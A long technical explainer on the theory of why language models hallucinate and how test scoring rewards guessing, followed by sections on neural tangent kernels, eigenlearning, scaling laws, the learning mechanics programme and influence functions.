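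The two sums differ by at most $1/N$. The intuition is that if one removes a random statement from the corpus, it is new relative to the rest exactly when its fact appeared only once. The share of such statements is the *singleton rate*, $\mathrm{sr}$. With probability at least 99%, any algorithm trained on $N$ examples then satisfies:

$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

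Here $|E_c|$ is the number of false answers to prompt $c$. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula gives less. They also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it has seen and guesses uniformly on the rest, and they prove an upper limit on its error rate. For $\mathrm{sr} = 20\%$ and $\delta = 0$, the two formulas give:

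| Training examples | Minimum error rate of any calibrated model | Error rate one calibrated model is sure not to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no useful limit | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With enough data the minimum approaches 19.5%, so for large corpora the theorem is nearly exact.

The singleton rate indicates how many facts are missing from the corpus. The facts that appear once are not the ones the model gets wrong, and the model in the last column answers all of them correctly. The rate is a share of statements, not of people. If 200,000 people each appear once in a corpus of a million birthday statements, the singleton rate is 20%, even if they are most of the people in the corpus. The error rate assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them. If users ask more about obscure people, the model will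 do worse.

Calibration also explains why a base model guesses when it could abstain. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the phrase appears in the training text, and people rarely write about a birthday just to say they don't know it.

This explains the three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but not a model that gives the same false answer every time, an error that a filter based on repeated sampling would miss. A calibrated model has to spread its guesses. If a model put all its probability on one wrong date for each unseen person, those dates would appear often in its output but hardly ever in real text, so $\delta$ would normally be large.

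### Models that cannot represent the pattern

Errors also arise when a pattern exists but the model can't represent it. Trigram models, the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. For example, a model might have to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". A trigram model uses only "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability $q$ in both cases. It is wrong with probability $1-q$ on the first prompt and $q$ on the second, so its average error rate is one half for any $q$.

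Kalai and colleagues generalize this to multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and one correct answer:

$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ 2\left(1 - \frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}(G)$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}(G)$ is the lowest error rate that any model in the family $G$ can reach on the Is-It-Valid task. For the trigram example, $C = 2$ and $\mathrm{opt}(G) = 1/2$. The bound has no calibration term, and more training data would not lower it.

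A modern example is counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the error can be traced to the model rather than the data.

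Three further causes of hallucination are also recognized in classification theory. Some questions are computationally intractable, such as decrypting a message without the key. Some prompts are unlike anything in the training data. The training data also contain falsehoods, which a model that imitates the data well will repeat, so even a perfectly calibrated model can give a consistent false answer.

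### Tests that reward guessing

These results concern base models. Developers try to remove hallucinations in post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these efforts only partly succeed because the field's main tests reward guessing. In May 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version under a title that emphasizes this point, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

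Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. The second model ranks higher, with 64% against 60%, although it has made 360 false statements and the first has made none.

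Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than an otherwise fair answer with some factual errors. They argue that adding tests for hallucination would change little while the tests that determine a model's standing still reward guessing.

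They propose adding a *confidence target* $t$ to the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $q$ gains from answering if:

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

This simplifies to $q > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the preprint), and 9 points for 0.9. With a target of 0.75, the guessing model in the example falls from 640 points to −440, while the cautious one stays at 600.

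Some school examinations already deduct points for wrong answers. For language models, the new element is a confidence target stated in the prompt. Without a stated target, no model is best under every hidden penalty, because a cautious model wins under some and a bold one under others. Stating the target allows one model to be best at every target by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds it. An auditor can check for this behavior by comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers at different targets, without asking the model for a probability.

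The mathematics is simple and certainly correct, but the causal claim is less secure. The preprint shows that the tests reward guessing, but it reports no experiment in which a developer changed the grading and hallucinations fell. Developers also use training signals other than these tests, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training on human preferences reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. If their explanation is right, a model trained with confidence targets will abstain more often on questions it would have got wrong. A laboratory could test this directly.

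### How far the assumptions hold

The reduction assumes error-free training data. Real corpora contain errors, but Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate, so the lower limit should still hold even though the proof does not cover this case. The assumption that each fact has only one wording is a bigger problem when applying the theorem. A corpus may give a birthday once in an obituary and once in a report of a birthday party. A program that counts identical sentences would record two singletons, although the corpus states one fact twice.

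Data cleaning causes a similar problem. Developers commonly delete duplicate documents before training. If they kept only one copy of each statement, the singleton rate would rise to 100%, yet the model could still learn the same facts. Deleting every fact that appears only once would lower the rate to zero, and the model would know less. The Good–Turing estimate is valid only for independent draws from the distribution, so an engineer has to count singletons before cleaning the data.

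Experiments with controlled data support the predicted relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran simulations in which they varied the share of facts that appear once, which they call monofacts. The hallucination rate started near 0% and rose roughly in proportion to that share. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. Miscalibration rose, and in some cases the hallucination rate halved, with the largest effects where monofacts were common. This result is consistent with the theorem, since a larger $\delta$ lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because a lower minimum need not mean fewer errors. The corpus of roughly 5,000 examples was also far smaller than the training data of a commercial model.

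The assumption that $\delta$ is small is the one most likely to fail in the products people use. Reinforcement learning doesn't minimize cross-entropy, and the GPT-4 histograms show worse calibration after it than before. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, most of the models tested by mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70%. That figure is based on the confidence models state after answering, so it doesn't measure $\delta$. But if post-training makes $\delta$ large, the theorem no longer implies that a chatbot must hallucinate. An engineer can use the singleton rate to explain a base model's errors, but needs other evidence to explain why they remain in the finished assistant.

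### Whether giving up calibration is enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination by being uncalibrated. They used Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem, whose setting has no prompts or "I don't know" responses. In that setting, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia.

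The basic version of the 2024 theorem also has a weakness, because its bound subtracts a term that grows with the size of the corpus. If one unseen statement in 1,000 is a fact, the bound is vacuous once the corpus has 1,000 documents, so the theorem does not rule out that more data would end hallucination. Kalai and Vempala removed the term by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements. In the 2025 version for arbitrary facts, the corresponding term shrinks as the corpus grows.

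Das and Srivastava removed the dependence on corpus size without the extra assumption. They used a model's *innovation rate*, the probability that it writes something outside its training data, and assumed that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If one in 1,000 unseen statements is true, then on average 99.9% of a model's new statements are false, however it chooses them. A model that never innovates never hallucinates, so in this setting the hallucination rate nearly equals the innovation rate. Calibration matters only because a calibrated model has to innovate when the missing mass is large.

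The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true rules out generalization. A program that has learned to count letters can write true sentences about words that were not in its training data, so Das and Srivastava's result does not apply to it. Even birthdays violate the assumption slightly, because anyone who has seen Einstein's birthday knows that the other 364 dates are wrong.

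Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the broader claim, made in several papers and news reports, that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. In a web post also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI says that hallucination isn't inevitable for language models either, since they can abstain when uncertain, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable. This is compatible with Das and Srivastava's result, because abstaining is a way of not innovating.

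A separate line of theory seems more optimistic. In *generation in the limit*, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an adversary picks a target language (an infinite set of correct strings) from a collection known to the algorithm, then reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a correct string that it hasn't seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. Their algorithm doesn't have to match the frequencies of real text and may produce only a small part of the language, so it avoids the pressure to make errors that calibration creates.

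Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allowed the algorithm to make errors forever, at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they constructed a collection that an algorithm can generate at that error rate but no lower. They also found collections for which no algorithm is guaranteed to produce even one correct new string.

The possible assignments of birthdays to an endless list of people form a collection of this last kind, because whatever date the algorithm names for a person not yet revealed, the adversary can choose a different one. All such collections are uncountable. This agrees with the statistical results, since a learner can eventually avoid errors if the facts follow one of a numbered list of patterns, but not if they are arbitrary. However, the theorems describe what happens after unlimited time, so they give no error rate for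 a model trained on a finite corpus.

Panigrahi and colleagues also studied breadth, the share of the target language that the algorithm eventually produces. For every breadth up to one half, they found collections of languages for which no algorithm can exceed that breadth, however much error is allowed.

### Limited memory as a rival explanation

In the singleton theorem, hallucinations come from facts that the model never saw. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) argue that a model with too little memory will accept falsehoods with high confidence even if it has seen every fact and is allowed to reject everything else.

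In this setting, $n$ true statements are scattered at random among a vastly larger number of plausible ones. The model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. A numbered list of rules, each of which accepts a random fraction $q$ of all statements, shows how memory limits accuracy. A given rule accepts all $n$ facts with probability $q^n$, so finding one that does means searching through about $q^{-n}$ rules. Storing its number takes $n\log_2(1/q)$ bits. With 10 bits per fact, the rule accepts every fact and one falsehood in 1,024. Each further bit per fact halves the number of accepted falsehoods.

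Guo and Li prove that no method does better when facts are sufficiently rare. Under logarithmic loss, the optimal use of memory is to give all facts the same high score, most falsehoods a score of zero, and a fraction $q$ of falsehoods the same score as the facts. A developer cannot remove the high-scoring falsehoods by raising the threshold, because any threshold that excludes them also excludes the facts.

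The model could reduce false acceptances by also rejecting some facts, but eliminating them would take much more memory. With 10,000 true identification numbers among $10^{13}$ possible ones, accepting exactly the right ones takes about 31 bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, the model would accept nearly 10 billion false numbers. The number of bits needed per fact grows with the number of plausible falsehoods if the model must make no errors, but not if it is allowed a fixed error rate.

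Small networks trained to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters gave some false strings scores as high as those of true ones, as the theory predicts. The separation between the scores of true and false strings corresponded to about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates reached. When training put more weight on recognizing true strings, the networks missed fewer of them but accepted many more false ones. When training put little weight on true strings, the scores of both true and false strings spread out, which the theory does not predict.

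Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers). In twelve runs, the information was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't measurably improve the final trade-off. The adapters stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the networks trained from scratch. A large model may therefore have much less room for a particular set of facts than its parameter count suggests.

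This account can explain why a model confidently repeats the same falsehood, which the singleton theorem cannot. However, the experiments measured whether networks recognize true strings, not whether they write false ones. The proof also assumes that the facts have no pattern and that the model uses its memory optimally.

The two accounts suggest different fixes. If the model never saw the fact, it should abstain or look the answer up. If it saw the fact but lacked the memory to store it precisely, Guo and Li suggest that more training on such facts might lead it to set aside more memory for them. The evidence for this is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. Access to a reference text helps in both cases.

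A developer with access to the training data can start to tell the causes apart. If a chatbot invents a court case, she can search the corpus for the real precedent. If it isn't there, the model had nothing to recall, and adding it to the training data should correct the answer. If it appears many times, missing data is a poor explanation, and she can train a larger model on the same text to see whether the invention disappears. If it does, the smaller model lacked either the memory to store the precedent or the ability to represent the pattern the question depends on. Failure on an arbitrary fact, such as the year of the judgment, would suggest too little memory, because such a fact has no pattern to represent.

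## Wide networks treated as kernel regression

As the layers of a neural network become very wide, training it can become equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method whose behavior statisticians can work out in advance. They can then calculate which parts of a task the network will learn from a given number of examples and which parts it will get wrong. For this kind of network, a developer who suspects that a model is too small for a task could calculate whether a larger one would still make the same errors, instead of training it to find out.

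### Linearizing the network

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, and $\theta_0$ for the parameters before training. If training moves the parameters only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion is accurate:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ gives how much the output on $x$ would change per unit change in each parameter. It stays fixed during training because it is evaluated at the initial parameters. The right-hand side is therefore a linear regression with one feature per parameter, although it can be a very complicated function of $x$.

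Suppose the output on a training input $x'$ is too low by $r$. A small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta r\,\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$, and this changes the output on any other input $x$ by $\eta r\,K(x,x')$, where:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

The *neural tangent kernel*, which Arthur Jacot and others introduced in 2018, measures how much training a network on one input affects its output on another.

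Suppose a network trains on two photographs, a husky and a wolf, and the kernel is 1 between each photograph and itself and 0.9 between the two. If training minimizes squared error in small steps, the sum of the two errors shrinks at a rate of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ and their difference at a rate of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The network thus learns the average of the two labels 19 times faster than it learns to tell the animals apart.

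The sum and the difference are the *eigenvectors* of this small kernel, and the two rates are its *eigenvalues*. Over a distribution of inputs, the kernel has *eigenfunctions* $\phi_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and any target is a sum of components $v_i\phi_i$. If data is unlimited and the network's output starts at zero, the part of component $i$ still missing after training for time $t$ is $v_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.001 takes a thousand times as long to learn as one with an eigenvalue of 1.

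### How much of each component is learned

With limited data, some components stay partly unlearned however long training lasts. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a simple formula for the *learnability* of each eigenfunction, which is the share of the component that the fitted function contains on average over training sets:

$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

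The number $\kappa$ is the same for all components and depends on the number of examples $n$ through:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n$$

Here $\delta$ is the strength of any penalty on large coefficients, and it is zero if the model fits the training data exactly. As $n$ grows, $\kappa$ falls. Components with eigenvalues well above $\kappa$ are almost fully learned, and those with eigenvalues well below it are hardly learned at all. For $\kappa = 0.01$:

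| Eigenvalue | Share of the component learned | Share of its squared size left as error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 83% |

If a target contains these three components in equal amounts, the third accounts for 99% of the error from incomplete learning. An engineer can then trace the error to that component's small eigenvalue. According to the formula, correcting it requires either enough data to bring $\kappa$ below 0.001 or an architecture whose kernel gives the component a larger eigenvalue.

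How much data that takes depends on all the eigenvalues. Suppose they are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and $\delta = 0$. The sum is then about $\pi/(2\sqrt\kappa) - 1/2$, so $\kappa = 0.01$ corresponds to about 15 examples and $\kappa = 0.0001$ to about 157. Ten times as much data reduces $\kappa$ by a factor of about 100. For a component with an eigenvalue of 0.001, going from 15 to 157 examples raises learnability from 9% to 91%.

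The full formula for the expected squared error on new data also includes label noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left(\sum_i (1-L_i)^2 v_i^2 + \sigma^2\right)$$

The fraction in front measures how strongly the fit amplifies noise and unlearned components. In the example above, it is about 2. It becomes very large if the first $n$ components are almost fully learned and the rest are not learned at all. This growth produces the peak in double descent.

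When $\delta = 0$, the learnabilities add up to exactly $n$, so each training example adds one unit of learnability, divided among the eigenfunctions. Raising one eigenvalue increases the learnability of that component and reduces that of the others, so no kernel can learn every function well. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that this conservation law holds exactly, but their formulas for learnability and error are estimates that assume the kernel's features can be replaced by independent Gaussian ones without changing the result.

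The estimates also require the input distribution and the target, which a developer rarely knows. They can explain an error, but unlike a generalization bound, they do not guarantee a limit on it.

The theory also predicts that the first few training examples increase the error if the target is a single component with a small enough eigenvalue. This happens because the regression fits those examples with a different component, one that has a larger eigenvalue and agrees with the target on them. With the eigenvalues in the example, the error increases in this way for every component except the first.

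### Predictions compared with trained networks

Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested the formulas on finite networks with four hidden layers of 500 units each. The tasks included learning eigenfunctions on artificial inputs and distinguishing two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. For the image tasks, they estimated the eigenvalues numerically from a large sample. They then calculated the expected error for different amounts of training data and compared it with the error of trained networks. The two were close in every case. In one experiment, the agreement held for widths down to 20 units.

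These were small networks of the simplest type, on tasks with two classes. The evidence for larger networks is indirect. *The Eigenlearning Framework* cites work by Wei and others, who found excellent agreement between similar formulas and kernel regression on CIFAR-100, using kernels taken from image networks called ResNets. That test confirms the formulas for the kernels, but it doesn't show that the trained ResNets behave like their kernels.

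The same theory can help an engineer decide whether a network needs more data or more training. Stopping training early acts much like a penalty on large coefficients. Early in training, $\kappa$ depends almost entirely on training time, so extra examples don't help. The errors on training data and new data are nearly equal at this stage. Later, $\kappa$ depends on the number of examples, so extra training doesn't help, and the training error is far below the error on new data. Simon, Dickens and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on different amounts of data had nearly the same test error until those with fewer examples became limited by their data.

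### A target that a fixed kernel learns slowly

The linear approximation keeps the features fixed, while practical networks change theirs during training, so a kernel's predictions can be far too pessimistic. For example, Simon, Dickens and colleagues consider *parity*, the question of whether an even or odd number of input bits are on. With 21 bits, the kernel of a fully connected network needs at least 943,718 examples, or 45% of all possible inputs, to bring the squared error below 0.01. But parity is hard for many other methods too, so a fairer comparison needs a target whose relevant input variables are easier to find.

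Take 1,000 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let the first be a switch. If it is $+1$, the correct output is a copy of the second input, and otherwise a copy of the third:

$$y = \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_3$$

A fully connected network's kernel treats all inputs the same way, so all 499,500 products of two inputs have the same eigenvalue and the same learnability. The learnabilities add up to at most $n$, so each product's learnability is at most $n/499{,}500$. Learning 90% of the two products that matter therefore takes at least 449,550 examples. With 10,000 examples, the squared error is at least 0.48, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero.

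A learner that can choose its features needs only about 1,000 examples. In such a sample, the second and third inputs each have a correlation of about 0.5 with the output, while the chance correlations of the others almost never exceed 0.15. The learner can pick out the second and third inputs and look at the roughly 500 examples in which they differ. In those examples, the first input alone determines which of the two matches the output, so the learner can easily find it.

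A neural network can do something similar. Early gradient steps strengthen the weights on the second and third inputs, which makes the effect of the switch easier to learn later. The network would need more examples than this idealized search, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite proofs that, on related targets, networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods.

### Lazy and rich training

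Whether a wide network changes its features during training depends on how its output is scaled. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of $N$ units, and training has to change its output by about 1. If the output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by $\sqrt N$, each unit needs to change by only about $1/\sqrt N$, because $N$ such changes add up to $\sqrt N$. With 10,000 units, each changes by about 1%. The features hardly change, so the linear approximation holds, and researchers call the training *lazy*. If the sum is divided by $N$ instead, each unit has to change by about 1, however wide the network is. The features then adapt to the data, and the training is called *rich*.

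Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and others that shows both regimes in one network. A student network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a teacher with three. Multiplying the output by 0.1 made the student's weights grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss still fell. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a network has found the relevant features.

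*Maximal-update parametrization*, or μP, keeps training rich at any width. It specifies how to adjust the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider so that training still changes its features by a similar amount. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a language model gets wider, so developers would have to find it again for each size. Under μP, it stays nearly constant, so they can find a good learning rate on small models and use it for a large one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory, which describes infinite width, does not fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

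### Fine-tuning language models

The linear approximation is more plausible for fine-tuning than for pretraining. A pretrained model already has useful features, so adapting it to a new task may require only small changes to its parameters. The relevant kernel is then computed at the pretrained parameters rather than at a random starting point. Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly linear. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also relies on the approximation and cites empirical support for it.

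In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out that the approximation held under some conditions and failed under others in the 2023 study by Malladi and others. A meaningful prompt was important. If a model has to judge a film review, for example, asking it to complete a sentence such as "It was" with "great" or "terrible" keeps the task close to what it learned in pretraining.

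Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore make fine-tuning more linear by penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. Without the penalty, their upper bound on this distance grows in proportion to training time. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the distance after time $t$ is at most a constant times $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. They also bound the difference between the predictions of the real model and its linear approximation, but this bound still grows with training time, so it is most informative for short runs. A very strong penalty keeps the model close to its approximation but can prevent it from learning the task.

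Where the approximation is good, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues find a strong correlation between the kernel's eigenvalues and how well the model adapts. This lets a developer compare choices of layers for a LoRA update before training any of them. The paper's title is broader than its theory, which describes fine-tuning that the penalty has made nearly linear and assumes squared error. Applying the theory to long reinforcement learning runs would be risky, because they can take a model much further from its starting point.

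When fine-tuning is nearly linear, the change in the model's output on a new prompt is a weighted sum of kernel values between that prompt and the fine-tuning examples, so the kernel is also useful for training data attribution.

### Scaling laws

Kernel regression also offers a simple model of *scaling laws*, in which a network's test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the compute used in training. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, as above, and the squared coefficient $v_i^2$ of the $i$-th component is proportional to $i^{-1.1}$. With $n$ examples, kernel regression learns roughly the first $n$ components. The error is then roughly the sum of the remaining squared coefficients, which is proportional to $n^{-0.1}$, so ten times as much data lowers the error by 21%. In this model, the power law is smooth because there are many components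 of steadily decreasing size, and more data allows more of them to be learned.

Europa Press reported in May 2026 on a study of this kind by Alexander Atanasov, Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan at Harvard. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to examine scaling and overfitting. They argue that in high-dimensional data, random fluctuations combine into a few effective parameters and can make learning more stable. One such parameter is $\kappa$, which stays above zero even when $\delta = 0$, so the fit behaves as if it had a penalty when none was added. Atanasov compares current scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which described planetary orbits before Newton explained them.

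Explaining a real scaling law means predicting its exponent from the data and the network before measuring it. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay on LessWrong, calls this a valuable test because the exponent is a single number that depends on the data, architecture and training algorithm together. Simon, Kunin and colleagues say no theory can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings. Proposed explanations for the exponent include the dimension of the data and power laws in the structure of tasks, and the architecture and optimizer may also matter.

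The closest attempt so far is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which covers the case where data is the limiting factor. It uses two measurements of a text corpus: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Roughly, these can determine an exponent because a larger corpus lets a model detect weaker correlations and so use more distant tokens, and the second measurement gives the improvement in prediction from that longer context. The resulting formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the scaling of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Both datasets are small compared with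 the training data of commercial models.

A power law alone is weak evidence for any particular theory of language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes networks trained to predict the next step of a random walk, which has no grammar or meaning. Power laws fit the losses of these networks nearly as well as they fit losses on natural language, and sometimes better. The fitted exponent also depends on how researchers treat the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of data can remove. Leaving it out of the fit can more than halve the exponent.

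### The learning mechanics programme

In their April 2026 paper, Simon, Kunin and colleagues group this work with other research under the name *learning mechanics*. They want a mathematical theory of training, tested by experiment as in physics, that predicts overall quantities such as the average loss without following every parameter. They prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous worst-case bounds. A worst-case bound for a large class of functions has to allow for randomly labeled photographs like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. An average-case theory can use the structure of real photographs, but it gives no guarantee if its assumptions about them are wrong.

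The programme also includes results about nonlinear training, including one about *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss around the current parameters. When a network trains on its full dataset with learning rate $\eta$, sharpness typically rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. On a quadratic loss with curvature $s$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta s$. If $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so the parameters overshoot by more each time. In real networks, these oscillations push the parameters toward flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness. Researchers can now predict the path of the parameters in this regime quite accurately, but they cannot yet fully explain why sharpness rises in the first place.

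Simon, Kunin and colleagues respond to several reasons for doubting that such a theory is possible or useful. One objection is that decades of work have failed to produce one. They reply that the success of deep learning is recent and has supplied many new phenomena to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that language models are too complicated to derive from first principles. The researchers concede that this will take a long time but argue that theories of individual parts are already useful, citing μP, new optimizers and kernel-based attribution methods.

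A third objection is that people care about a model's high-level behavior, which a theory of parameters and gradients cannot describe. Simon, Kunin and colleagues answer that researchers need to study neural networks at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. To those who expect AI to solve the problem first, they reply that researchers will probably work alongside AI for some time, and that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves.

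Some critics want a theory of data instead, but the paper argues that both are necessary. Kernel regression illustrates why, because the eigenvalues depend on both the network and the inputs, and the coefficients depend on the task. In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, a critique of the paper, one reader argued that theory's failure to explain the most advanced language models suggests that the missing complexity lies in the data. The reviewer replied that the 2016 experiments with random labels had already shown that a theory of generalization must account for what the network is trained to learn, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful in practice.

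The reviewer's main complaint in *Quick Paper Review* is that most of learning mechanics explains results people already knew. μP is the notable exception, but the reviewer says it can also be derived from experiments or toy models. The reviewer also sees "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network" through this programme, let alone to audit one rigorously. Simon, Kunin and colleagues leave that work to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope to help by precisely defining terms such as "feature" and explaining how mechanisms form during training.

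## Influence functions and the search for responsible training data

Learning mechanics describes average behavior over a whole task, but an engineer investigating a single wrong answer wants to know which training examples caused it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too much computation, but an *influence function* estimates the results of all those runs from one trained model. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974 in robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate.

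### Deriving the formula

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the average training loss, and give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The minimum moves to a new point $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell(\theta(\varepsilon), z_i) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(\theta(\varepsilon), z) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\theta'(0) + \nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z) = 0$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for $\theta'(0)$ shows how the parameters respond to the extra weight. If $\phi$ is the quantity the engineer cares about, such as the loss on the query that went wrong, then:

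$$\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

The example's gradient gives the direction in which it pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns this push into a movement, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. The query's gradient then gives the effect of that movement on the answer. Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$.

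For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which minimizes the average of $\frac12(\theta - x)^2$ over the four numbers. The second derivative is 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the influence of 10 on the mean is 6. Removing 10 should shift the mean by $-6/4 = -1.5$, but the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual shift is $-2$.

The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature from before the removal. Removing 10 leaves three of the four original terms, so the curvature falls to 3/4, and dividing $-1.5$ by 3/4 gives the actual shift, $-2$. With 10,000 numbers, the error would be one part in 10,000, but it grows again if the engineer removes a large group. For example, removing both 3 and 10 shifts the mean by $-2.5$, while their two influences add up to only $-1.25$.

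### Where networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction, that training has reached this minimum, and that the change in weights is small. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions.

Suppose a network multiplies two of its parameters together. The values 2 and 3 then give the same output as 1 and 6, so the parameters can move from one pair to the other along a path of constant loss. The curvature along this path is zero, and a Hessian with zero curvature in some direction has no inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also cite evidence of negative curvature, which means that the parameters are not at a minimum.

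Developers also tend to stop training before the loss stops falling. Suppose someone estimates the mean above by starting at 0 and taking one step, equal to one eighth of the sum of the differences between the numbers and the current estimate. The differences sum to 16, so the estimate ends at 2. Without the 10, they sum to 6 and the estimate ends at 0.75, a shift of $-1.25$. The influence formula, applied at 2, instead gives $(2-10)/4 = -2$.

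Influence functions assume a small change to the training data, but an engineer often wants to remove thousands of examples at once. Even the effect of a single example is hard to isolate, because training is random. Two runs on identical data start from different parameters and see the examples in a different order, so the resulting models may differ by more than the effect of the example.

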